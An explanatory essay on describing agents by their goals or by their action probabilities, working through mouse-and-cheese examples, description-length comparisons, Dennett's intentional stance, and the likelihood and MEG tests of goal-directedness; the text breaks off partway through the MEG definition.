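# Describing agents by their goals or by their action probabilities

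## Two descriptions of the same agent

In economics, psychology and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a firm, a robot or a program that plays a game. People commonly describe what an agent does in one of two ways. An *action-probability description* states how likely the agent is to take each possible action in each situation. A *goal description* states what the agent is trying to achieve, what environment it acts in and how well it pursues its goal, and the reader has to work out the actions from these. An economist who assumes that a firm sets its prices to maximise profit is using a goal description, while a statistician who tabulates how often the firm raised its prices after a rise in costs is using an action-probability description. Both descriptions may be accurate for the same firm,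 which raises the question of when the goal adds information that the table lacks.

### A mouse and a piece of cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse at the centre of a grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its action-probability description is then a table with two rows.

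| What the mouse observes | Probability of going left | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheese on the right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The goal description is a sentence: the mouse seeks the cheese, and mostly goes the right way about it.

Relating the sentence to the table requires a few definitions. These follow *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which takes them from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. A *history* $h$ is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid h)$ of each action $a$ after each history $h$. If a short summary of the history, called the *state*, contains everything that matters, the policy can use the state instead. The mouse's history is a single observation, and the table is its policy.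 *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) points out that someone who knows a system's policy knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur.

The *environment* $\mu$ is the policy's counterpart. It gives the probability $\mu(o\mid h,a)$ of the next observation $o$ when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. A *reward function* $r$ scores single steps, and a *utility function* scores whole histories or outcomes; for the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues set the utility at +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each further step into the future shrinking the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Chance usually plays a part, so what an agent can aim at is the *expected return*, the average over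 everything that may happen:

$$V^{\pi}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\Big[\,r(hao)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,V^{\pi}(hao,a')\Big]$$

Here $hao$ is the history extended by the new action and observation. In words, the value of an action is the average reward from the next step, plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does after that. An *optimal policy* always picks an action with the highest value, given that the agent also chooses optimally afterwards.

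The last piece is the *planner*, the rule that turns a goal and an environment into a policy. A perfect planner yields an optimal policy, and would send the mouse to the cheese every time. To get 80 per cent the planner has to make errors, and there is more than one way to write errors in. Orseau and colleagues use a planner that takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$; with $\varepsilon=0.2$ it reproduces the table exactly. MacDermott and colleagues use a *soft-optimal policy*, which favours better actions without excluding worse ones. For a single choice with utility $U$ it has the form

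$$\pi_\beta(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid h,a]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid h,a']}}$$

where $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches the optimal one. Setting $\beta=\ln 2$ gives going towards the cheese a weight of 2 and going away from it a weight of ½, and 2 divided by 2½ is 0.8: the same table again.

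The two planners agree only about this piece of cheese. Put down a bigger one, so that the gap in utility between getting it and missing it doubles. The $\varepsilon$ planner still predicts 80 per cent. The soft-optimal planner, with $\beta$ unchanged, predicts 16 times out of 17, or about 94 per cent. "The mouse seeks the cheese" is therefore not a definite prediction until someone says how the mouse errs. (Computational rationality, an approach that derives behaviour from a goal, an environment and the agent's own limits, tries to derive the errors too instead of leaving them to the modeller.)

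### What the goal contributes

The relation between the two descriptions can now be put exactly:

$$\text{goal}+\text{environment}\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{planner}\ }\;\text{policy}$$

A goal description generates the policy once the environment and the planner are specified. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write this relation as a conditional probability, P(Actions | Goal, Environment). The environment is necessary because the goal alone does not determine any action. A mouse that seeks cheese turns left in one grid and right in another. For simplicity, Baker and colleagues assume that the agent perceives its environment completely. Without that assumption, the formula should use the environment the agent believes it is in. If the cheese moves without the mouse noticing, the mouse will go to the old place with the same goal as before.

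The two descriptions therefore agree about what the mouse does, since both give 0.8. McGregor and colleagues argue that a mechanistic account and an account in terms of goals and beliefs are two explanations of the same behaviour of the same system, not competing hypotheses or descriptions of different types of system. They also show that every system with inputs and outputs has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one, and that it generally has many.

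A goal that every action satisfies equally well fits any system. The goal of producing exactly the actions that the system produces fits any deterministic system, which is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to its own text. Because such trivial goals are easy to make up, finding a goal description that fits an agent tells us next to nothing about it. Whether the goal description is *better* than the table of action probabilities is worth arguing over, but people who say it is better may mean quite different things.

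### Four senses of "better"

They may mean that the goal description is shorter. To show this, they would have to write both descriptions in the same fixed language and compare their total lengths. One would contain the whole table, and the other would contain the goal, the environment, the planner and any information needed to record the agent's errors. The mouse example can't show this, because the mouse's table has only two rows and can hardly be shortened. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this as an objection to defining agents by compression, since a goal can't shorten the already very short policy of an agent that makes only one binary choice. A goal can make the description shorter only when the agent faces many situations.

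Someone who describes an agent by its goal may also mean that the goal predicts the behaviour we have observed. The evidence for this is a record of actions and the probability that each description assigned to them. It needs a baseline, since a goal that predicts a left-or-right choice correctly half the time does no better than chance. A goal can at best match a complete and correct table of action probabilities, because that table contains the probabilities with which the agent acts. But observers rarely have such a table. They usually estimate one from a limited number of trials, with many rows based on one case or none, and a goal can predict behaviour better than an estimated table of this kind.

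A more demanding claim is that the goal description holds in new situations. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that shows how this could be tested. The mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left 30 per cent, so the mouse chooses right. An observer who tabulates this behaviour records only "right". Now suppose the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this. The goal description predicts that the mouse will switch to the left. If the experimenter instead keeps the original cheese odds but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands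 on the side opposite to its choice, the goal description predicts the same switch, because choosing left now usually takes the mouse to the right. If the mouse kept choosing right in both cases, that would show that "it seeks the cheese" was only a summary of its old behaviour.

This sense is easy to confuse with the previous one, since both concern prediction. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure captures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the range of situations the system actually visits. A spurious goal can predict well there because it is correlated with the true one, and then fail when the situation shifts. People naturally expect a goal to keep predicting behaviour in new situations. Baker and colleagues review experiments in which infants who had watched an actor take an efficient route to a goal expected an efficient route to the same goal after the surroundings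 changed. This is evidence about how observers reason, and the agent may still not act as they expect.

Someone who says that the mouse went left *because* it wanted the cheese is making a claim about the cause. A goal can fit something without having caused it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The goal of reducing the flow of water fits the rock perfectly, but the flow had no part in making the rock that size, and a wider pipe would not produce a bigger rock. Evidence of a cause would have to show that the behaviour would have been different if its effects had been different. Another approach is to look inside the agent for parts that represent the cheese and parts that compare ways of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues expect that such mechanistic work could identify goals more robustly than studying behaviour can.

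### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the predictive claim its best-known form. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked when it is useful to predict a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he named the *intentional stance*. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied any mice in mazes. His main example is a chess-playing computer. An opponent who cannot follow its program, let alone its circuits, can still predict its move by working out the best one, given the computer's goals, the rules and position, and the information it has. The prediction fails if the opponent is mistaken about any of these or if the computer's design is flawed. On Dennett's account, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for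 predicting it. Whether the computer "really" has beliefs does not matter, because the calculation is the same whatever one calls them. He defends the stance as a useful way to predict and explain, and makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, three examples from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). They distinguish *devices*, described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, from *agents*, described by the function they optimise. A falling stone could be said to want to reach the ground, but one would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. The thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so it matters little which description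 one uses.

For the game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go in 2016. The network takes in a board position and outputs probabilities for the next move. It does not search through possible continuations (a separate part of AlphaGo does that), and it plays at a high level even with the search switched off. It is a pure policy in the sense defined above, a mechanism that only reacts. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers with no visible pattern, while the goal description "It wants to win at Go" takes six words. A goal description can therefore suit a system very well even if the system does no planning, so the success of the description is no sign that the system plans.

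Those six words are much more useful for predicting the result of the game than for predicting the moves, because they state the goal but leave out the planner, which is the hard part for Go. Someone who plays worse than the network can use the goal to predict that it will probably win, but often can't tell where it will place its next stone. Dennett admitted the same weakness for chess, where the prediction fails if the person making it is not as good as the computer at finding the best move.

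### What shaped the agent and what the agent pursues

The thermostat and the network look less like agents when one asks how they respond to change. Kenton and colleagues observe that if someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, although its designers would probably have built a different one had they known. Most policies produced by reinforcement learning also stay fixed after training, and only retraining in the altered environment would produce a different one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

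An agent's goal can differ from the standard applied by the process that produced it. The *selection criterion* is what the process favoured, such as reproductive success in natural selection or reward in training. The *pursued goal* is the outcome that the finished agent steers towards, including when circumstances change. For example, natural selection favoured mice that left more offspring, and an appetite for rich food helped them do so. A mouse will eat cheese that contains a contraceptive. The goal of getting food predicts this, but the goal of leaving offspring predicts it only if we also assume that the mouse is unaware of the drug. The goal of leaving offspring also predicts that a mouse that could detect the drug and foresee its effect would leave the cheese alone. Selection for offspring gives no reason to expect this, because the mice it acted on never encountered such cheese.

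## When a goal is the shorter description

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three methods for doing this, and argued for working with rewards partly because they are shorter than policies. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line and applies it to driving. A program that has learned the right reward from human drivers can work out how to drive without a record of what each driver did in each situation.

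Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the claim as a "presupposition", which seems the right word. Ge's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts four-legged robots and simulated highway driving among the method's successes. These show that inferred rewards are useful, but a shorter description might have worked as well. The claim is also about tasks, and a task can have a short definition even if the behavior of the agent performing it takes pages to describe.

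Campolo (2020), in *Goals and short descriptions*, makes the corresponding claim about agents. The claim rests on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Campolo writes a deterministic policy as a string with one action for each observation, then asks how short a program can print that string when given data about the environment, such as the map of a maze. Most such strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

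Policies trained on a simple reward are among those that a goal describes more briefly than a list of action probabilities. In Campolo's example, every square of a maze has the same small negative reward except the exit, which gives a reward of 1. The procedure that assigns these rewards only has to identify the exit on the map, and it works unchanged in larger mazes. Combined with a training algorithm, it gives the best moves in all of them. In this sense, "it wants to get out of mazes" is a short description of many policies at once. If the rewards varied from square to square with no pattern, writing them down would take about as much room as writing down the moves.

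### Counting the bits in a grid

An agent in an open 10 by 10 grid can move up, down, left or right, and it always takes a shortest route to the top left corner. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a table of its moves for the 99 squares other than the corner takes 198 bits. Naming its goal, one square out of 100, takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

Those 6.6 bits don't determine everything in the table. Only one move is best in the 18 squares that share a row or column with the corner, but up and left are equally good in the other 81. If the agent has a fixed habit in each of these 81 squares and the habits follow no pattern, recording them takes another 81 bits, for a total of about 88. A regular habit, such as going left whenever possible, takes only a few bits. There are 48,620 shortest routes from the opposite corner, so someone who knows only the goal can predict that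 the agent will arrive after 18 moves but has little idea which route it will take. Mistakes also take bits to describe. If the agent always takes a wrong move in ten particular squares, identifying the squares takes about 44 bits and recording the moves takes up to 16 more.

The planner's length also counts. Suppose a program that finds shortest routes on a map takes 250 characters, or 2,000 bits. For this one grid, the goal description is then about ten times as long as the table. But the same planner works for any number of mazes. The table below compares the lengths of the two descriptions in bits. Each maze has 100 squares and exactly one route between any two squares, so there are no ties to break.

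| What the description covers | Table of moves | Planner, goals and any maps |
|---|---|---|
| One open grid with the goal in a corner | 198 | about 2,010 to 2,090 |
| 100 mazes, for a reader who has the maps | 19,800 | about 2,660 |
| 100 mazes, with the maps included | 19,800 | about 20,660 |
| One maze with the exit in each square in turn, map included | 19,800 | about 2,840 |

A map takes 180 bits, because the grid has 180 pairs of neighbouring squares and each pair may or may not have a wall between them. Including the maps eliminates the saving on 100 different mazes, and a better code would not restore it. When there is only one route between any two squares, the best moves contain the same information as the map and the exit together. The moves run along every corridor, so a reader can redraw the map from them, or work them out from the map and the exit.

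Campolo's argument avoids this problem by treating the environment data as given, although he concedes that he has not fully specified what those data include. Treating them as given is reasonable when the reader already knows the environment. Otherwise, the case for describing an agent by its goal is strongest when the same map is used for many goals, as in the last row, because moving the exit changes many of the best moves but none of the walls. Larger environments also strengthen this case. In an open grid of 100 by 100 squares, the table of moves takes 19,998 bits and naming the goal takes 13.3, though recording habits that have no pattern could add another 9,801 bits.

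So far we have compared the goal description only with a square-by-square listing of the policy, but some policies have much shorter descriptions. In the open grid, the rule "Go left until you reach the wall, then go up" reproduces one of the shortest-route policies. It mentions no goal, requires no search and is much shorter than a route-finding program. In a maze, an agent following this rule soon gets stuck, and no equally simple rule works in its place. To show that the goal description is shorter, we have to compare it with the shortest description that doesn't use a goal. For simple behaviour in simple surroundings, the goal description will often be longer.

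A small error can also do more damage in a compressed description. One wrong entry in the table makes the agent's move wrong in one square, while a few wrong bits in the goal's coordinates can place the goal in the opposite corner and make every move on the way there wrong. Campolo concludes that if training expands a reward into a policy, a small mistake in the reward can produce an arbitrarily large mistake in the policy.

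### A goal for every policy

The best-known objection to goal descriptions is that every policy is optimal for some reward. For a policy $\pi$ without randomness, the trivial goal of producing exactly its own actions amounts to the reward function

$$r_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ collects the full reward at every step, so no other policy can do better. If the agent's life can end early, the reward must also stop for good once the agent departs from $\pi$. Otherwise the agent might gain by departing once to live longer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this argument to claim that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, discusses his example of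 a robot that just twitches. The robot maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever its twitching brings about and 0 to everything else.

We want to exclude goals that just restate an agent's policy, but it is hard to find a principle for doing so. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, wants "human well-being" to count as a goal but not "the particular policy" that an agent follows, and admits to not knowing how to draw the distinction in theory.

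Counting bits is one way to draw it. In the grid, $r_\pi$ contains the whole 198-bit table, and the reader still needs a planner to get the moves out again. A goal made up in this way therefore gives a longer description than the table it came from. Campolo replies to Shah along these lines, holding that what matters is how complex the reward is compared with the size of the environment. (Orseau and colleagues build a similar preference for simple goals into their statistical test.)

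The *Comment* compares the lengths of whole programs. A Python program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over, or it could model the entire world, work out the consequences of each possible twitch and choose the one with the highest utility. The second program would be longer and would predict no better. The *Comment* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as a utility maximiser.

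The length of a program depends on the language, so, as Campolo notes, one has to fix a language before measuring anything. The *Comment* answers that changing the language can shift the result by at most a constant number of bits. That constant is negligible only when there is a lot of behaviour to describe. A language with a built-in command for shortest routes might cut the planner in the grid example from 2,000 bits to 10, which would make the goal a shorter description than the table even for a single grid. Over thousands of mazes whose maps the reader has, the goal is the shorter description in either language.

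Shah's objection was originally part of an argument about coherence. Coherence arguments hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences exposes itself to a sure loss. For example, someone who will pay a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry and a cherry for an apple can end up with their original apple and three pennies fewer. If every policy maximises some utility function, it is hard to see how such arguments could force an agent to have goals in any interesting sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit. Grace may well be right about which kinds of agent are likely to come about, but this doesn't affect which description of a given agent is shorter.

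### Short policies without a goal

The policy of an agent that moves left in every square takes 2 bits to write down. The goal "to move left" is equally short, but few people would call the agent goal-directed. If having a short goal were enough to make an agent goal-directed, the simplest machines would qualify most easily.

In the discussion under Campolo's post, one explanation for why an agent that always moves left doesn't seem goal-directed is that it does nothing to make sure it can still move left if something goes wrong. Another is that its goal is too local, since it concerns only the agent's own output. The *Comment* reaches the same conclusion without either idea, by comparing programs that predict the agent. "Move left" is already a complete program for doing so, and adding a goal and a planner only makes it longer.

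The suggestion about locality leads to a different restriction, that goals score only outcomes, not actions. MacDermott and colleagues adopt it for their measure of goal-directedness. Under this restriction, some policies can't be the only best one. Suppose an agent circles a block of four squares, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1, and the reward depends only on which square it enters. At square 2 the agent could step to 1 or 3. It steps to 3, so if circling is the only best policy, entering 3 must be worth more than entering 1. At square 4 it has the same choice but steps to 1, so entering 1 must be worth more than entering 3. No reward on squares can satisfy both conditions. At most, it can make the agent indifferent between circling and something else.

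But the effect of restricting rewards to outcomes depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. If the agent's footprints count, a suitable reward can make circling the best policy again. The restriction also doesn't exclude the utility function made up for the twitching robot, because that function scores only consequences. Scoring outcomes must be combined with a penalty for complicated goals, and even then someone has to decide which features of the world are simple enough to include in a goal.

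### The time it takes to unpack a goal

A short description may take a very long time to turn into a prediction. A commenter on Campolo's post gives the example of a chess program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games by playing against itself. The sizes in the example are invented but plausible: 100 bytes of code to recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes for the training program, and a billion bytes for the trained network. Judged by Kolmogorov complexity, the description is about 50,000 bytes long, because a computer could run the training program for a year and then use the resulting network. The commenter had been thinking of the network itself, which is what runs when the program chooses a move.

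Both answers are correct for their purposes, but only one description helps someone who wants to know the next move this evening. One remedy is to count computation as well as length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A year of computing at $10^{15}$ steps per second adds only about 75 bits, compared with 400,000 bits for 50,000 bytes, so the training program still comes out far shorter than the network. For the waiting time to matter, the measure has to give running time much more weight.

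Penalising computation more heavily doesn't always favour the table. Looking up a move is faster than planning one, but few people have the table, and working through a chess program's source code by hand would take a very long time. Dennett's shortcut of working out the best move may be less accurate, but it takes far less effort, which is why the *Comment* prefers it in most contexts.

The best description then depends on who is making the prediction. Shah replied to the *Comment* that, for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. Shah's *Intuitions* gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Before we knew how it was trained, the best description we had was "It wants to win." Once we know that it learned by playing against itself, we can predict that it will probably cope badly with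 tricks it never met in training, such as standing still to turn invisible. The length of the shortest possible program doesn't depend on what the observer knows, but no general procedure can compute it. In practice, people compare the shortest descriptions they have found, and a goal may be the shortest only because nobody has yet understood the mechanism.

### Describing the world in fewer bits

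*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) connects goals with short descriptions in another way. In its example, a code for states of the world uses short strings for worlds with a finished house and long strings for worlds with a pile of lumber. A builder who turns the lumber into a house reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world in this code.

The general result relies on a basic fact of information theory. If a model gives outcome $x$ the probability $P(x)$, the best code for that model spends $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits on $x$, so likely outcomes get short strings. Wentworth starts from a utility function $u$ and constructs a model in which the outcomes with high utility are the likely ones:

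$$P_u(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}2^{u(x')}$$

(His version also has a positive scale factor in front of $u$, here set to 1.) The string for $x$ then takes $\log_2 Z-u(x)$ bits, so each extra unit of utility saves one bit. Let $Q_\theta$ be the probabilities of the outcomes when the agent makes choice $\theta$. The average length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}\big[-\log_2 P_u(x)\big]=\log_2 Z-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}\big[u(x)\big]$$

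Since $\log_2 Z$ does not depend on the choice, the choice with the highest expected utility also gives the shortest average description. For the mouse and its cheese, with utilities of +1 and −1, the model gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so their strings take 0.32 and 2.32 bits. The average is 0.72 bits if the mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.32 bits if it always does.

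Wentworth splits the average length into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}\big[-\log_2 P_u(x)\big]=H(Q_\theta)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_\theta\,\|\,P_u)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the actual probabilities are from those of the model. If the agent cannot change the entropy, maximising utility means making the world resemble the model as closely as possible. If it can, it may achieve higher utility while matching the model less closely. The mouse that always gets the cheese matches the model less well than the mouse that gets it 80 per cent of the time, but its average description is shorter. Commenters on the post noticed that the formula closely matches part of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, which also represents an agent's preferences as a probability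 distribution.

If an agent values every extra paperclip and there could be any number of them, its utility has no upper limit. $Z$ is then infinite, and $P_u$ is no longer a proper probability distribution. In this case, Wentworth drops $Z$ and compares only the differences in description length between outcomes, which remain finite.

The description that gets shorter in this equivalence is a description of the world, in a code made to suit the goal. The result also holds for every utility function, including the one made up for the twitching robot. The equivalence therefore doesn't prove that goals give short descriptions of agents. $P_u$ also doesn't have to exist anywhere in the agent. Wentworth explains in the comments that neither distribution is the agent's own model, and that there need not even be an identifiable optimiser.

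A commenter's example shows how much the two kinds of compression can differ. Suppose specifying the state of the world takes 100 bits, and someone dislikes $2^{98}$ of the possible states, chosen at random, and likes the rest. Bringing about a state they like shortens the description of the world only from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth considers this a strength of his account, because preferences that three quarters of all states satisfy are easy to satisfy. But the disliked states have no pattern, so a complete list of them would take about $10^{30}$ bits, and a description of the agent that had to include this goal would be impractically long. The twitching robot's policy, by contrast, fits in a single word, although its twitching need not bring the world any closer to a particular state.

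## Testing a goal against observed behaviour

Suppose we have a record of what an agent did and want to know whether a goal accounts for it. Any description that gives the probability of each action also gives the probability of the whole record, which statisticians call the *likelihood*. A description with a higher likelihood encodes the record in fewer bits, so we are still comparing lengths, but now we count the length of the encoded data as well as the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues use likelihoods to compare goals with mechanical rules, while MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance, so the two tests can disagree about the same animal.

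### Devices against agents

Orseau and colleagues assume that a system is either a device or an agent. A device follows some rule $d$, and an agent has some utility function $u$ and the $\varepsilon$ planner, which makes mistakes at a fixed rate. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, and so averages over all the candidates:

$$P(\text{record}\mid\text{device})=\sum_d w_d\,P(\text{record}\mid d),\qquad P(\text{record}\mid\text{agent})=\sum_u w_u\,P(\text{record}\mid u)$$

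The weights $w_d$ and $w_u$ express how plausible the observer finds each candidate beforehand, and each set of weights adds up to 1. The observer also starts with even odds between device and agent, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{device})+P(\text{record}\mid\text{agent})}$$

Averaging penalises flexibility, because a set of rules that can fit almost any behaviour must spread its probability over many possible records, leaving little for the record that occurred.

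Both averages have simple formulas in the cases that Orseau and colleagues test. Suppose there are $A$ possible actions and exactly one is best at each step. If the agent makes $m$ mistakes in $T$ steps, and the observer considers every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then

$$P(\text{record}\mid u)=\frac{1}{(A-1)^m}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}}$$

The devices are tables with separate action probabilities for each *context*, meaning each situation that the device can tell apart. If the system was in context $c$ on $T_c$ occasions and took action $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, averaging over all possible tables gives

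$$P(\text{record}\mid\text{device})=\prod_c\frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+A-1)!}$$

We can apply these formulas to the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. In ten trials, the cheese is on each side five times, and the mouse goes towards it four times out of five on each side. The goal of getting the cheese gives this record a likelihood of 1 in 495. The table gives it 1 in 900, because we have to estimate two probabilities for the table but only one error rate for the goal. The odds are therefore about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the goal. After 100 trials with the same proportions, they are about 5 to 1.

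A mouse with a habit of turning left always gets the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. Its overall success rate is still 80 per cent, but after 100 trials the odds are about 440,000 to 1 in favour of the table. This is because all its mistakes happen when the cheese is on the right, and a goal with a single error rate can't express that pattern.

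### Balloons in a grid

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Orseau and colleagues chose its movements themselves, then asked whether it was better described as an agent or a device. Each candidate agent had one of four goals, each to reach a different balloon. The candidate devices could respond only to their last move and to whether a wall, an empty square or a particular balloon was directly in front of them. This gives 24 contexts and about $10^{14}$ possible rules, even without randomness.

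The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower numbers are better. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Movement of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
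| Changing goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Guessing each of the 25 moves in the circle at random would give 34.66, so the balloon goals do worse than guessing. The devices do much better because the same contexts recur. A table gives the first move in a new context a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time that context recurs, the table gives the move a probability of 2/5 the second time, 1/2 the third and 4/7 the fourth.

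The journey straight to the balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and the detour does so by about 98,000 to 1. The detour is stronger evidence, despite being clumsier, because the record is longer and the balloon is hard to reach. Random guessing would score 91.50 for 66 steps. Even with its wrong turns, the triangle moved towards the balloon far more often than a system without the goal of reaching it would have.

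For the random movement, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. I would be wary of reading much into that, because guessing at random gives 138.63, which is better than either description. The formula has to divide all the probability between devices and agents, so here it only shows which description assigns less probability to patterns that aren't there.

The case in which the triangle changes its goal required a new kind of agent. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.14, because half of the journey looks like a mistake whichever balloon is the goal. The device scores 64.49, which is much better, since lower scores are better. Baker and colleagues had observed that people often change goals partway, so Orseau and colleagues also allowed agents to do so, with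 a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. This lowers the agent's score to 30.30, well below the device's. Allowing changes adds little to the score of an agent that never changes its goal, at most $\ln(t+1)$.

### The candidates decide the verdict

The same triangle on the same path was thus classified as a device or an agent depending on which agents the observer had considered. Similarly, a triangle that follows walls could also be described as wanting to avoid them. That goal was not among the four candidates, so the test shows only that a simple reflex predicts the movement better than the goal of reaching a balloon does. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

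The agents in the experiment also come with a map of the grid and a planner that has already worked out the best route to each balloon, while the devices detect only one square ahead. The scores don't account for this advantage. The test is fair to an observer who already knows the grid and can plan. An observer who has to count the bits needed to describe the map and the planner, as in the comparison of description lengths, would need a longer record before preferring the agent.

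Admitting every possible rule as a device would remove the arbitrary list, but it would also make every agent a device. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting each program by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so the device description of an agent can be worse than the agent description by at most the number of bits needed to write the planner, which makes little difference on a long record. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which counts against devices that plan. But if agents can still plan without penalty, almost everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, though how heavy is a matter of judgement.

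### Soft-optimal policies

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than uniform chance does, without needing a list of rival devices. It requires a planner that can represent every level of competence, because otherwise a mouse that is bad at getting cheese would count as not wanting it.

MacDermott and colleagues choose the planner using the *principle of maximum entropy*, which is to assume nothing beyond what we know. If we know only an agent's average utility, many policies are consistent with it. We should predict with the most random of them, because any other would assume a pattern in the agent's mistakes for which we have no evidence. For a single choice, the most random policy is the soft-optimal one, and each level of average utility has its own value of $\beta$.

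When the agent makes a series of choices, the planner works backwards from the last one. In state $s$ it gives action $a$ the value

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s',a')}\Big],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum. When $\beta$ is large, it is close to the value of the best next action, as in ordinary planning.

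It is also slightly more than that value. If two next actions are both worth $v$, the formula gives $v+\frac{\ln 2}{\beta}$, so the planner prefers a state with two equally good ways forward to a state with one. This bonus conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of rational choice, which requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still does so when both are mixed with the same third lottery. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying Independence only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. With two further axioms for choices, the soft-optimal policy is the only one possible. On this account, whether to plan softly depends on whether the agent values being able to choose. MEG uses the soft planner only as a neutral guess about mistakes, without assuming that the agent values being able to choose.

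### Working out MEG for the mouse

For a policy $\pi$ with $|A|$ actions available at each step, and a known utility function $U$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

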